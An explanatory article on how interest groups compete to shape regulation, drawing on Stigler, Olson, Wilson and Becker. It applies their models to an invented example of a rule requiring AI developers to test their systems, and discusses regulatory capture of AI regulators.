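# Competing interest groups and the fight over regulation

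## What it means for groups to compete over a regulation

Governments regulate by telling private parties what they must or may not do: how much weight a truck may carry, what a drug company must prove before it sells a pill, who may practise dentistry. Nearly every rule leaves some people better off and others worse off, and people on both sides try to change it. Economists and political scientists call people or firms with a shared stake in a policy an interest group, whether or not they act together. Interest groups compete when they try to influence the same rule, and since the 1960s economists have built models to predict which group prevails and how much everyone else loses from the contest.

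Groups compete to influence the public authority that makes a rule. In the United States, Congress usually passes a broad statute and a federal agency then writes the specific rules under it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final version. A group that loses in Congress can therefore try again at the agency. The competing groups include the firms that must comply, the people who stand to benefit, such as patients, passengers or people who live downwind of a factory, and the advocacy groups that claim to speak for them. Interests rarely divide neatly between these groups. A small firm may welcome a rule that burdens its larger rival, and workers may side with their employer.

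### The testing-rule example

Suppose a legislature must decide whether to make the developers of advanced AI systems test those systems before release. Three developers of equal size would pay for the tests, and 100 million residents would gain from fewer accidents. The legislature can choose no rule, a light rule or a strict rule. Later sections apply each model to these invented numbers to make the models easier to compare.

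| Gain or loss, in millions of dollars | Three developers together | 100 million residents together | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light testing rule | −20 | +60 | +40 |
| Strict testing rule | −90 | +120 | +30 |

Total welfare is the sum of the gains and losses, with a dollar counting the same whoever receives it. The light rule is best by that measure. The developers still lose 20 under it, but the residents could in principle compensate them in full and keep 40.

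The table also shows deadweight cost, which is value that a policy destroys rather than transfers from one group to another. If the light rule is replaced by the strict one, the developers lose another 70 and the residents gain only 60, so 10 is destroyed. If the light rule is replaced by no rule, the developers save 20 and the residents lose 60, so 40 is destroyed. Here a victory for the developers wastes four times as much as a victory for the residents, though only because of the numbers chosen.

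The example is much simpler than a real dispute. It assumes that everyone knows the size of the gains and losses, though no real legislature does. It also assumes that the three developers have identical interests and that no fourth company is waiting to enter the market.

### How groups act on a regulator

The most obvious way for a group to influence regulation is lobbying in the narrow sense, where its representatives meet officials and argue for what it wants. Groups also offer money and votes. The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that a political party needs votes and resources, and that an industry seeking a favour must be ready to supply both. The resources can be campaign contributions, a businessman's time running a fund-raising committee, or jobs for party workers. Stigler conjectured that so many politicians are lawyers because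 everyone needs a lawyer, so a company can reward a congressman by sending work to his firm.

Agency officials do not run for election, but some move between their agencies and the industries they regulate. Ernesto Dal Bó's review of the field, *Regulatory Capture* (2006), covers this "revolving door" alongside lobbying with information and coercive pressure. It is hard to prove that the prospect of a job changed a decision. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, became a vice president at a company the agency supervised. They consider this no more than a plausible case.

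Groups also compete by supplying evidence, because agencies have to justify what they do. Tran and colleagues gathered 2,664 substantive comments from groups and individuals to US agencies on 40 AI-related matters. Businesses sent more comments than any other category, 709, but comments from civil society organisations cited about 2.3 times as many sources as business comments of equal length. The number of sources a comment cites is little indication of how persuasive it is, and being cited by the agency may not be a sign of much influence either. The same paper reports Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that the binding text did not change in roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment.

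Groups can also punish a regulator for a decision. A firm can sue, or ask friendly legislators to cut the agency's budget. Carpenter and Moss distinguish such threats from implicit bribes, because even a regulator who sincerely wants to serve the public may back off to avoid the fight. A firm can also threaten to move its operations out of the jurisdiction or to withhold its product there. That threat is more effective against a single state than against a large country, and ineffective if the firm has nowhere better to go.

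The last channel is harder to see. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a systematic review of 39 studies, covers influence that comes from closeness, shared identity and common networks. An official who spends years around people in an industry may come to see its problems as they do, without taking money from them and possibly without noticing the change.

### One group or many

Stigler's article is the classic statement of the view that a single industry buys its regulator. He argued that the state has the power to coerce, which even its mightiest citizens lack, and that an industry can use that power to raise its profits. The industry may seek a cash subsidy, barriers against new competitors, curbs on substitute products, or fixed prices. He held that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry", and that the same theory could explain exceptions that are openly burdensome, such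 as heavy taxes on whiskey.

Stigler's leading case was the American quota on imported oil. He estimated that it cost consumers $5 billion a year or more, and suggested that the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Any part of the difference that nobody received was deadweight cost. The industry chose the wasteful quota because existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer to refining, while a quota let them keep the gain to themselves.

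Stigler argued that consumers put up with this because they vote rarely, on bundles of issues, and a person who loses a few dollars to one policy has no reason to study it. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined enemies, and he cannot stay in office on the support of everyone who mildly dislikes oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards. On the producers' side, Stigler borrowed the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups with little at stake (ProMarket, 2021).

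This picture leaves out opposition, which appears throughout Stigler's own evidence. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, and the railways, which were losing freight to them, wanted the limits low. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Farmers, who owned nearly a million trucks, wanted the limits high. Stigler compared the states and found higher limits where farms had more trucks, where the average rail journey was long (so that trucks were less of a threat to the railways) and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limit for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

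Stigler found something similar in occupational licensing, which shuts out unlicensed competitors. An occupation that serves the general public meets little resistance to licensing. Where customers can act together, he expected them to weaken, delay or prevent the law. Veterinarians did obtain licensing later in states with more livestock relative to the rural population, where farmers had more reason to object. This is weak evidence, and Stigler called the wider set of licensing results "not robust", but it still suggests that more than one group can influence a regulator.

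When many groups compete over a regulation, the result depends on who pushes back and how hard. The political scientist Elmer Schattschneider made a related point about the "scope of conflict". *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* describes it as an inverse relation, in which business has less influence over the outcome as the public takes a greater part in the fight. Proposals for tripartism, which gives public interest groups a formal role alongside the regulator and the firm, rest on the same idea.

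AI regulation seems to involve many competing groups. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence (2025)* warns that the leading AI companies might capture a central regulator, and that the regulator would also face groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies, health care providers and schools. Those groups, which the testing-rule example does not account for, might want strict rules for reasons that have little to do with safety.

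### Who organises, who wins, and whether the result is good for everyone

These are three separate questions, and arguments about regulation often run them together.

Whether a group organises depends on whether its members will contribute to joint action. Under the strict testing rule, each developer has $30 million at stake and each resident $1.20, so the developers are far more likely to hire lobbyists. But organising does not guarantee winning. Tran and colleagues left mass-comment campaigns out of their data partly because earlier research found that they have little measurable effect on final rules. A group can also win without organising if politicians expect its members to remember the issue on election day.

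Whether a group has won depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the legislature adopts the light rule, the developers are 20 worse off than with no rule but 70 better off than with the strict one. A newspaper could fairly report the vote as a defeat for the developers if the legislature had been about to choose no rule, or as a lobbying victory if it had been about to choose the strict one.

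Knowing which group won also doesn't settle whether the policy was good. The economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, later made this point about two American cases described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can afford this more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 likewise led many smaller banks to exit. Such rules may improve health or safety on balance and still favour the biggest firms.

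Stigler thought one could infer a policy's real purpose from whom it benefited. Carpenter and Moss object that this makes the theory nearly impossible to refute. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who observed that any regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners "is virtually certain to succeed". The objection is a good one, because in the testing-rule example somebody comes out ahead under either rule, even if the legislature chose the rule by drawing lots.

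### Regulatory capture

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in Stigler's article, although it has become the usual name for what he described. Definitions vary a lot, and *Law Proofing the Future (2026)* quotes two from Dal Bó's review. The broad one covers any process by which special interests affect state intervention, and the narrow one covers only monopolies that manipulate the agencies meant to control them. The broad definition is too wide for most purposes because it would count every successful petition as capture, while the narrow one would leave out a market with three developers.

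Carpenter and Moss offer a more usable definition, in which regulatory capture is regulation steered repeatedly away from the public interest and toward a group's interest by that group's own intent and action. Someone who alleges capture therefore has to give an account of the public interest that others could dispute, show that policy moved away from it toward the group's interest, and show that the group's efforts plausibly caused a good part of the move. Carpenter and Moss write mostly about industry, but they accept that a labour union or an activist group could also capture a regulation.

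Few allegations of capture meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. Historians often quote an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney told a railway president that the new federal railway commission could be made useful to the railways. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records a prediction and gives no evidence of what the commission did. In their view, even the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board falls short. By Stigler's account, the board had not let in one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, but it is still hard to prove that the airlines' own actions produced that result. Carpenter and Moss concede that so strict a standard will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are the more common mistake.

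The first of the three requirements is awkward because people define the public interest differently. Some identify it with what democratic majorities repeatedly choose, others with a calculation of total welfare, and Carpenter and Moss don't choose between these definitions. The choice matters in the testing-rule example. Residents hugely outnumber developers and do best under the strict rule, so a referendum would adopt it, while the welfare calculation favours the light rule. If the developers lobbied a strict rule down to a light one, someone who trusts majorities could call it capture, while someone who goes by total welfare would call it an improvement. Stigler noticed the same difference between majority choice and total welfare, remarking in a footnote that if people could sell their votes, a minority with more to lose could stop a majority with less to gain.

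Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests have reduced the benefits of a regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation. By the welfare measure, safety advocates who pushed the legislature from the light rule to the strict one would have achieved weak capture, because total welfare would fall from 40 to 30. Capture is strong when the public would do better to abolish or replace the regulation. Carpenter and Moss call capture corrosive when firms get a rule loosened, or left unenforced, against the public interest. Developers who persuaded an agency to ignore the light rule would be an example, and total welfare would fall by 40.

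Stigler mostly had in mind rules that keep competitors out. The testing-rule example cannot represent such rules when they do more harm than good, because both of its rules are better than no rule and neither protects the three developers from a rival.

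## Who organises: small groups with large stakes and large groups with small ones

Many American political scientists of the 1950s assumed that people with a common interest would organise when they needed to. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that a group might not do so even if every member is rational, agrees on the goal and would gain from reaching it. His argument is still the usual explanation of why the developers in the testing-rule example are more likely than the residents to hire lobbyists. Economists call a stake a concentrated interest when it is held by a few, each with much to gain or lose, and a diffuse interest when it is spread thinly over many.

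### Why large groups fail to act

Olson started from the benefits that groups seek from government. A tariff raises the price that every producer in the industry can charge, including those who gave nothing to the campaign for it, and a testing rule protects residents who have never heard of it. He called such a benefit a collective good, meaning that if one member of the group has it, the others cannot feasibly be excluded. Members can therefore free ride, enjoying what others have paid for without contributing.

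Mancur Olson assumed that members of a group weigh the cost of contributing against their own gain and ignore everyone else's. In a large group, one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference, so the other members have no reason to react if that person gives nothing. A rational, self-interested member therefore gives nothing unless the group has selective incentives, which are punishments for people who don't contribute or private rewards for people who do.

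Olson argued that people in a large group will hold back even when they can see that the whole effort fails if everyone does the same. He compared them to firms in a competitive market, which would often earn more if they all cut output and let the price rise. Each firm goes on producing because its own output is too small to affect the price. He also used the example of taxes. Citizens are often fiercely patriotic and need the law and order that states provide, yet no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions.

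Suppose a collective good costs C and is worth V to the whole group, and one member gets a fraction F of that value. That member will pay for the good alone if F × V is greater than C. If the good comes in larger and smaller amounts, the member stops buying when another dollar spent would bring them back only a dollar. That dollar would still bring the group 1/F dollars, or three dollars if the member has a third of the group's stake. Even small groups therefore tend to buy too little of the good.

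In the testing-rule example, F is one third for a developer and one in 100 million for a resident. Suppose the legislature is choosing between the strict rule and no rule.

| Who decides | Stake | Spending | Rise in the chance of winning that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | $30 million | $1 million | 3.3 points |
| Three developers acting as one | $90 million | $1 million | 1.1 points |
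| One resident | $1.20 | $1 | 83 points |
| All residents acting as one | $120 million | $1 million | 0.83 points |

The residents as a group would have more reason to spend the million than the developers have. But no resident will give a dollar, because it would have to raise the chance of the rule by 83 percentage points to be worth giving, and no single dollar could do that. Under the light rule each resident gains only 60 cents, so giving a dollar would lose money even if it guaranteed the result.

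Olson sorted groups by whether one member's contribution matters to anyone. In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough to pay the whole cost. An intermediate group has no such member but is small enough for people to notice who is not contributing, and its members may or may not reach a deal. In a latent group, nobody notices whether any one member contributes. The three developers could be privileged or intermediate, depending on the price of winning. If a $20 million campaign would certainly stop the strict rule, any one of them would gain by paying for it alone. At $40 million none would, though two could split the bill and still gain $10 million each, and each of the three would rather let the other two pay. Olson predicts that the residents won't match that $40 million, even though it would take only 40 cents each, a third of what the rule is worth to them.

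The outcome changes when members have unequal stakes. If one developer had $60 million at stake and the other two $15 million each, the largest would pay for the whole $40 million campaign and the others would ride free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

### The lobbies that exist

Business lobbying in the mid-twentieth century fitted this account well. Of 1,247 organisations in an index of lobbying reports from the late 1940s, 825 represented business. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Firms did free ride on these associations. Olson cited an estimate that in almost half of all trade associations a handful of members paid nearly half the cost, and about 5 per cent of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers contributed about half its money. A lobby funded by a few large firms can still have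 a high organised share (the fraction of the group's total stake that the lobby represents), because those firms hold most of the stake.

Business might have had more lobbies because it had more to gain from Washington, so the count of lobbies doesn't show that small numbers were the reason. Buchanan and Tullock (1962) proposed in *Pressure Groups, Special Interests, and the Constitution* that groups invest in political organisation when they expect to profit from it. In their account, when one group wins a special favour, others see that organising pays, and the process continues until every group has organised. Olson's logic implies that it would stop well before then, because large groups would see the profit and still fail to act.

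He did find one pattern that is harder to explain by money alone. Individual industries won tariffs and tax loopholes, but business as a whole, a latent group of thousands of firms, failed to stop progressive taxation and the growth of social welfare laws.

Some very large groups had powerful lobbies too. Olson explained these lobbies as by-products of the organisations' other activities. In his account, doctors joined the American Medical Association largely for its journals and its help in malpractice suits, and their dues also paid for a lobby that few would have funded on its own. University professors got their journals and conferences from separate learned societies, and their professional association never acquired comparable power.

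His most detailed case is the American Farm Bureau Federation. From 1914 the federal government shared the cost of "county agents" who taught farmers better methods, and many states paid for an agent only where farmers had formed an association. Those associations combined into a national body, which had 466,000 members in 1921. By 1933 it had 163,000, although it had meanwhile helped to pass laws that farmers liked. Membership then rose to 1,275,000 by 1947, as state bureaus set up insurance companies and cooperatives that reserved their benefits for members. Olson observed that the Bureau seemed to grow fast when polls and elections suggested that its policies were least popular.

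This is fairly good evidence that many farmers were not joining for the politics, though farm incomes also collapsed and recovered over the same period. The size of such a lobby is therefore a poor guide to what its members want, since a farmer who joined for the car insurance may disagree with the Bureau about farm subsidies. The political scientist John Mark Hansen, by contrast, held that political benefits are a necessary part of the decision to join and matter most when they are under threat, according to reading notes on his work at adambrown.info.

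### Whether size is the problem

Olson claimed that the larger a group is, the further it will fall short of achieving its common interest. Critics have accepted much of his account of free riding but rejected this claim. The sociologist Pamela Oliver and her co-author wrote that the claim does not hold up under close technical analysis, because the effect of size depends on whether the good costs more to provide when more people share it. Keeping poison out of a river costs the same whether a thousand or a million people drink from it, but a million people include more potential contributors.

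Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, traced Olson's claim about group size to the assumption that every unit of effort is equally burdensome. In their model, several groups compete for a prize, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Members choose their own effort while taking everyone else's as given, so they still free ride. Esteban and Ray let the burden of each extra unit rise, because someone who already gives two evenings a week to a campaign will find a third harder to spare.

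Whether larger groups are more likely to win depends on how fast the burden of effort rises. Let α be the percentage by which the burden of the next unit of effort grows when a member's effort grows by 1 per cent. If α is 1 or more, larger groups are more likely to win, even if the members have to divide the prize among themselves. If α is smaller, larger groups are still more likely to win as long as the part of each member's benefit that does not shrink with numbers is at least 1 − α. If α is one half, for example, at least half the benefit must be like clean air, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and the rest can be like a fixed sum of money. When members must divide the whole prize, each member of a larger group ends up with less, even if the group is more likely to win.

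In the testing-rule example, Esteban and Ray's equations give very different answers depending on α. If α is 1 for companies and residents alike, only the total stake on each side matters, and the residents have a 54 per cent chance of getting the strict rule. If the burden does not rise, only the stake per member matters, and the residents' chance is one in 25 million.

The second answer is probably much closer to the truth. Esteban and Ray expect the burden of contributing to rise steeply for people who give time or have little money, and less steeply for wealthy groups that can write cheques. They also assume that the first bit of effort is no burden, which is an important assumption when there are 100 million people. Suppose each side has already spent $1 million. Another dollar from one resident raises the chance of the rule by 0.000025 percentage points, which is worth 0.00003 cents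 to that resident. Another dollar from a developer on the other side is worth $7.50 to the developer. Raising the residents' $1 million would have required a cent from each of them, which is less than it costs to collect.

So Olson seems to be right about the residents, but mainly because each has so little at stake and so little effect. The political philosopher Russell Hardin made a similar criticism, according to the notes on his book at adambrown.info. He argued that a group's size is separate from whether it is privileged or latent, although the two often go together. A group of a million people could be privileged if it included one landowner who would gain enough to pay for everything.

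Field evidence on group size is mixed. *Group Size and Collective Action* compared 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that collectively guarded their forests, and medium-sized villages did much better than small or large ones. This counts against a simple rule that smaller groups do better, although villages where people know their neighbours are a poor model for a national lobbying campaign.

The economist Gary Becker later replied to Olson that only a group's relative efficiency in preventing free riding matters, so a group that does this badly can still beat one that does it worse.

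### Who pays when most members do not

Olson put consumers among the groups that "suffer in silence". Within a few years American consumer and environmental groups were growing fast, and Congress had passed demanding laws on car safety and clean air that put heavy costs on a few industries. Nearly everyone had a stake in safer cars and cleaner air, so by Olson's reasoning these movements should have been very hard to organise.

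Selective incentives, the private benefits that only members receive, partly explain why people join large groups. The blog Philanthropy Daily gives the example of a calendar of nature photographs that a group sends to its members. But by Olson's reasoning, such a benefit fully explains joining only if it is worth at least as much as the member's whole payment. If a member pays $40 in dues and receives a $10 calendar, the calendar does not explain the other $30, which is a gift to the cause.

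Robert Salisbury proposed in 1969 that political entrepreneurs start interest groups much as business entrepreneurs start firms, by offering members benefits in exchange for dues and taking a reward for themselves, such as a paid job running the organisation. Paul Sabatier notes in a survey of the theories that Salisbury followed Olson in treating material self-interest as the main motive.

In a 1971 appendix, Olson accepted within limits that entrepreneurs can help groups organise. In a small group, a leader whom the members trust can save bargaining time and work out who is bluffing. In a large, or latent, group, people still won't agree to share the costs voluntarily, so Olson thought a successful entrepreneur mainly has to devise selective incentives. Hardin objected that selective incentives and entrepreneurs are both better at explaining how groups survive than how they form. The objection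 seems stronger against selective incentives than against entrepreneurs, because an association needs many members before it can sell cheap insurance, while an ambitious organiser can begin with little more than time.

A politician can also do the organiser's job. The economist Richard Wagner pointed out that, to win votes, candidates may propose laws that help consumers or farm labourers, even if those groups have no lobby. Olson agreed, and had already noted that voting takes so little effort that many people ignore the effort altogether. In the testing-rule example, the residents have 100 million votes and the developers almost none, but those votes only help if residents notice what their representatives did.

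Organisers who need money can look for a patron. Hansen describes how firms and the government subsidised producers' groups and later unions, especially during the First World War, and how foundations afterwards paid for consumer and environmental groups. The political scientist Jack Walker put patrons at the centre of his explanation of how American interest groups begin. The Farm Bureau, at least in its early years, arguably fits Walker's explanation better than Olson's, because it was founded with public money before it had any insurance to sell.

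Patrons avoid the free-rider problem because one person decides whether to pay. The bottom row of the table would apply to a donor who cared about the residents' gains as much as her own money. She would spend $1 million to raise the chance of the strict rule by 0.83 percentage points, while a developer would need four times that effect to justify spending the same amount. A few wealthy donors act as patrons in AI policy. But a group that depends on one donor has to keep that donor happy, and the donor may want a stricter or looser rule than the residents do.

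Many people also give small sums because they think they ought to. According to notes on James Q. Wilson's *Political Organizations* at adambrown.info, some people join out of guilt whether or not the group needs them. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, wrote that Olson's claim that self-interested people will contribute nothing to a public good soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". In laboratory games where players can pay into a common pot, many do pay at first, though contributions usually fall as the game goes on.

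Olson knew about such moral motives but was reluctant to include them in his theory. If a feeling of moral worth counts as a private reward, he wrote, then every contribution is rational by definition and no evidence could refute the theory. This is a fair reason to leave moral motives out of a theory of trade associations, but a weaker reason to ignore them when predicting whether a safety group will exist. If only 10,000 of the 100 million residents each gave $100 out of conviction, they would raise $1 million. Olson could be right about the other 99.99 per cent of residents, and the group would still have a lobby.

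Conviction is a less dependable source of funding than a firm's interest in its profits. A developer will pay lobbyists for as long as a rule threatens it, including through the dull years when an agency writes the details. Public donations tend to rise after an accident or scandal and then fall.

### Wilson's four cases

James Q. Wilson sorted policies into four cases, according to whether people see the costs, and separately the benefits, as falling on a few or spreading over many. Buchanan and Tullock had already distinguished policies that help a few at general expense from policies that help everyone at the expense of a few.

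| | Costs fall on a few | Costs spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: unions against employers over labour law | Client politics: oil import quotas, occupational licensing |
| **Benefits spread over many** | Entrepreneurial politics: clean air, car safety | Majoritarian politics: old-age pensions from a general payroll tax |

In client politics, the situation Stigler had in mind, the winners organise and the losers hardly notice. In interest-group politics, both sides have lobbies and the result is usually a bargain. In majoritarian politics, neither side has many lobbies, so public opinion and party positions matter more.

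Both testing rules belong to entrepreneurial politics, because three developers pay and 100 million residents gain. By Olson's logic, such policies should almost never pass. Wilson argues that some do pass because an official, a journalist or a campaigner uses a disaster or scandal to make opposing them embarrassing. Ralph Nader, who attacked the American car industry over safety in the 1960s, was one such campaigner.

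The same rule can move from one category to another. If publishers and trade unions join the campaign for strict testing because AI threatens their income, some of the benefits become concentrated and the contest becomes interest-group politics. If the tests are expensive enough to keep out a fourth developer, the three existing developers may come to support them, and the contest starts to look like client politics.

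In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson relies on that last possibility. He cites Olson to argue that laws written specially for new technologies will tend to favour companies like Google and Facebook, and that courts should mostly apply existing general law. The argument works for rules that shut out newcomers. But when a rule costs large firms money and gives them no protection, Olson's logic implies that they will stop it, even if the public would gain. That logic therefore gives equal reason to expect too few safety rules and too many rules that protect large firms.

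### Whether a catastrophic risk is a diffuse stake

The $1.20 in the example represents ordinary accidents. Some safety advocates, meaning groups that press for binding rules on the risks of advanced AI, worry about disasters that could kill very large numbers of people. Each person could then lose their life, so the word "diffuse" may no longer fit.

Suppose the strict rule also cut each resident's chance of dying in such a disaster by 1 in 10,000. If a life is worth $10 million, close to the figures US agencies use, the rule is worth another $1,000 to each resident, or $100 billion to all of them, far more than the developers have at stake. Yet in the contest where each side has already spent $1 million, another dollar from one resident still raises the chance of the rule by only 0.000025 percentage points, which is worth 0.025 cents to that resident. For the dollar to pay for itself, the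 rule would have to cut the resident's own risk of death by 40 percentage points. In Olson's terms the residents are still a latent group, because their incentive to contribute depends on each person's tiny effect on the outcome as well as on the size of the stake.

The larger stake matters much more to people who care about others. Someone who valued every resident's life as much as her own would think the same dollar bought $25,000 of benefit, compared with $30 if the rule prevented only ordinary accidents. Moral conviction and patrons should therefore be especially important in campaigns about catastrophe. A person who would never notice a stake of $1.20 might also vote on the basis of a $1,000 one.

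All of this depends on a disputed probability. If the rule cut the risk by 1 in 10 million, it would be worth an extra dollar to each resident, about the same as the ordinary accidents. Two neighbours with identical values can therefore disagree by a factor of a thousand about how much they have at stake, and neither can easily prove the other wrong. Those who believe the higher number form an intense minority, while everyone else stays as passive as Olson expected.

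Olson discussed a similar case in a footnote about utopian movements. He wrote that if the promised benefit is practically infinite, even a minuscule increase in its probability could be worth one person's contribution, and a large group might then behave like a privileged one. He doubted that this was the best way to understand such movements, and noted that "mass movements" are usually not very large. He also counted people with an interest in peace among the unorganised, although a nuclear war would have killed many of them.

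Unlike an ordinary accident, a catastrophe would also harm the developers' own employees and shareholders, so all three firms might be safer if they all tested carefully. But each would pay the full cost of its own tests and receive only part of the benefit, so each has a reason to test less than the three together would want.

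## Becker's model of pressure groups pushing against each other

Olson's theory predicts which groups will have a lobby, but is less useful for predicting what happens when two lobbies want opposite things. Gary Becker modelled that contest in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983) and extended the model in *Public policies, pressure groups, and dead weight costs* (1985). His conclusion was more optimistic than Olson's or Stigler's, because he argued that the competition for favours that rewards powerful groups also leads governments to correct market failures.

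### Two groups and one budget

Becker divided society into a group that pays a tax and a group that receives a subsidy. The model also applies to regulation, since a testing rule makes developers worse off and residents better off, much as a tax on developers and a subsidy to residents would.

Suppose N taxpayers each lose T, and M recipients each gain S. A tax that leaves someone $10 worse off brings in less than $10, because people avoid some of it by working less or buying things they like less. Call the revenue from each taxpayer r(T). A subsidy worth S to the person who gets it costs the treasury more than S, because people change their behaviour to qualify for it. Call that cost c(S). The tax has to pay for the subsidy, which gives the budget equation:

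N × r(T) = M × c(S)

For example, 1,000 taxpayers each lose $10 and the treasury collects $8 from each. It spends the $8,000 on 100 recipients, at $80 each, and each recipient ends up $64 better off. The taxpayers have lost $10,000 and the recipients have gained $6,400. The $3,600 difference is deadweight cost, $2,000 of it from the tax and $1,600 from the subsidy.

Each group spends its members' money and time to produce political pressure, which it uses to try to change the size of the transfer. More spending produces more pressure. For the same total spending, a larger group produces less pressure because it has to use more of that spending to stop its members free riding. An influence function determines the size of the transfer from the pressure on both sides, the groups' relative numbers and any other relevant circumstances. One group's gain in influence equals the other's loss.

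Each group keeps spending on lobbying until another dollar from each member brings that member back exactly a dollar. Recipients reach this point when another dollar of lobbying raises the transfer by c′(S), the cost to the treasury of making them one more dollar better off. Taxpayers reach it when another dollar of lobbying cuts the transfer by r′(T), the revenue the treasury gets by making them one more dollar worse off. In the example, c′(S) is $1.25 and r′(T) is 80 cents, so recipients stop lobbying unless their last dollar moves the budget by at least $1.25, while taxpayers continue as long as theirs moves it by 80 cents. Waste on either the tax side or the transfer side of the budget therefore gives taxpayers an advantage.

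The contest is in equilibrium when both conditions hold at once, with each group taking the other's spending as given. Bullock (2008), in *Simulating the Effects of Supply and Demand Elasticities on Political-Economic Equilibrium*, calculated an equilibrium for a hypothetical farm market. The farmers spend $50.15 on politics and win a subsidy of 61 cents a unit, which is worth $34.55 to them. Consumers and taxpayers spend $41.27 on politics and lose another $41.93 because of the subsidy. Both sides would be better off if neither spent anything, but if only the farmers stopped spending, they would face a tax instead of a subsidy.

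### The testing rule as a contest

Becker did not tie his argument to one formula for influence. A common choice, which goes back to Gordon Tullock and which Esteban and Ray also made, sets each side's chance of winning equal to its share of total spending. Suppose the legislature is choosing between no rule and the strict rule, and a side with stake V spends x while its opponent spends y. The side's chance of winning is x/(x + y), and another dollar raises that chance by y/(x + y)². It therefore stops spending when

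V × y/(x + y)² = 1

When this holds for both sides, they spend in proportion to their stakes, so each side's chance of winning is its share of the combined stakes.

The developers have $90 million at stake. Suppose safety advocates organise a tenth of the residents' $120 million stake, or $12 million. The advocates then win 12 times out of 102, or 11.8 per cent of the time. The table shows this case and some variations, with money in millions of dollars.

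| Case | Developers' stake | Advocates' stake | Advocates' chance | Developers spend | Advocates spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the residents' stake organised | 90 | 12 | 11.8% | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Same, but the developers free ride on each other | 30 | 12 | 28.6% | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| Same, but the rule costs developers 120 | 120 | 12 | 9.1% | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| Same, but advocates' dollars are 7.5 times as effective | 90 | 12 | 50% | 22.5 | 3.0 |
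| 75 per cent of the residents' stake organised | 90 | 90 | 50% | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| All of the residents' stake organised | 90 | 120 | 57.1% | 22.0 | 29.4 |

Advocates can reach even odds by organising 75 per cent of the residents' stake, which is hard for the reasons Olson gave. Alternatively, they could get 7.5 times as much influence from each dollar, perhaps because officials trust them more or because an accident has just put the public on their side. The second route costs them $3 million, compared with $22.5 million for the first.

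The two sides also react differently to each other's spending. Starting from the first row, if the advocates spent another dollar, the developers would want to spend about $3.25 more. If the developers spent another dollar, the advocates would want to spend 43 cents less, because their chances would be too poor to justify the full amount. If the developers could visibly commit $12 million before the advocates moved, the advocates would not find it worth spending anything. The developers would prefer this to the first row, where they spend $9.3 million and still lose $10.6 million on average from the chance that the rule passes. A legislature might therefore hear from only one side even though both have a lot at stake.

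In *Do interest groups compete?*, Ando studied whether opposing groups reacted to each other when they lobbied over additions to the US endangered species list. The groups responded to costs and benefits, as Becker's model predicts, but the results did not support the idea that pressure from one group changes pressure from the other. This is only limited evidence against the model, because two sides with equal stakes in the contest above would not react to small changes in each other's spending either, and Ando had limited data on what the groups did. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the strategic part of the model holds.

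### What makes a group strong

A group that gets better at producing pressure will win a larger subsidy or pay a smaller tax. The table also illustrates Becker's reply to Olson that only relative efficiency in preventing free riding matters. In the second row, each developer considers only its own $30 million, and the advocates' chance of winning more than doubles. If free riding also cut the advocates' organised stake to a third, from $12 million to $4 million, their chance would go back to 11.8 per cent, and the two sides together would spend $3.5 million instead of $10.6 million.

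Becker's next result, as Bullock quotes it, is that "an increase in deadweight cost reduces the equilibrium subsidy." Suppose the tax in the earlier example became more wasteful, so that the treasury collected only 50 cents for each dollar the taxpayers lost. Cutting revenue by a dollar would then save the taxpayers $2 instead of $1.25, so they would lobby harder and the subsidy would fall. If the subsidy became more wasteful, each dollar of public money would do the recipients less good, so they would lobby less and the subsidy would also fall.

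The same thing happens in the testing-rule example if the strict rule costs the developers $120 million while the residents gain no more than before. The developers spend more, the advocates spend less, and the advocates' chance falls from 11.8 to 9.1 per cent. Their chance would fall just as much if the developers' cost stayed at $90 million and the residents' gain dropped by a quarter. Advocates therefore improve their odds if they make a test cheaper without making it less useful, or more useful at the same cost.

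Bullock used this result to suggest why governments support farm prices more often than the price of pencils. A subsidy wastes money by drawing in resources that would be worth more elsewhere. In his farm market, a subsidy that gives farmers $60 wastes $20 if output responds moderately to the price, and $38.25 if it responds more strongly. Total farm output cannot expand much because land is limited, but almost anyone could start making pencils, so a subsidy would produce far more pencils than people want.

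The result also implies that a more efficient tax system should lead to bigger government. If taxes waste less, taxpayers lose less from each dollar the treasury raises and have less reason to resist.

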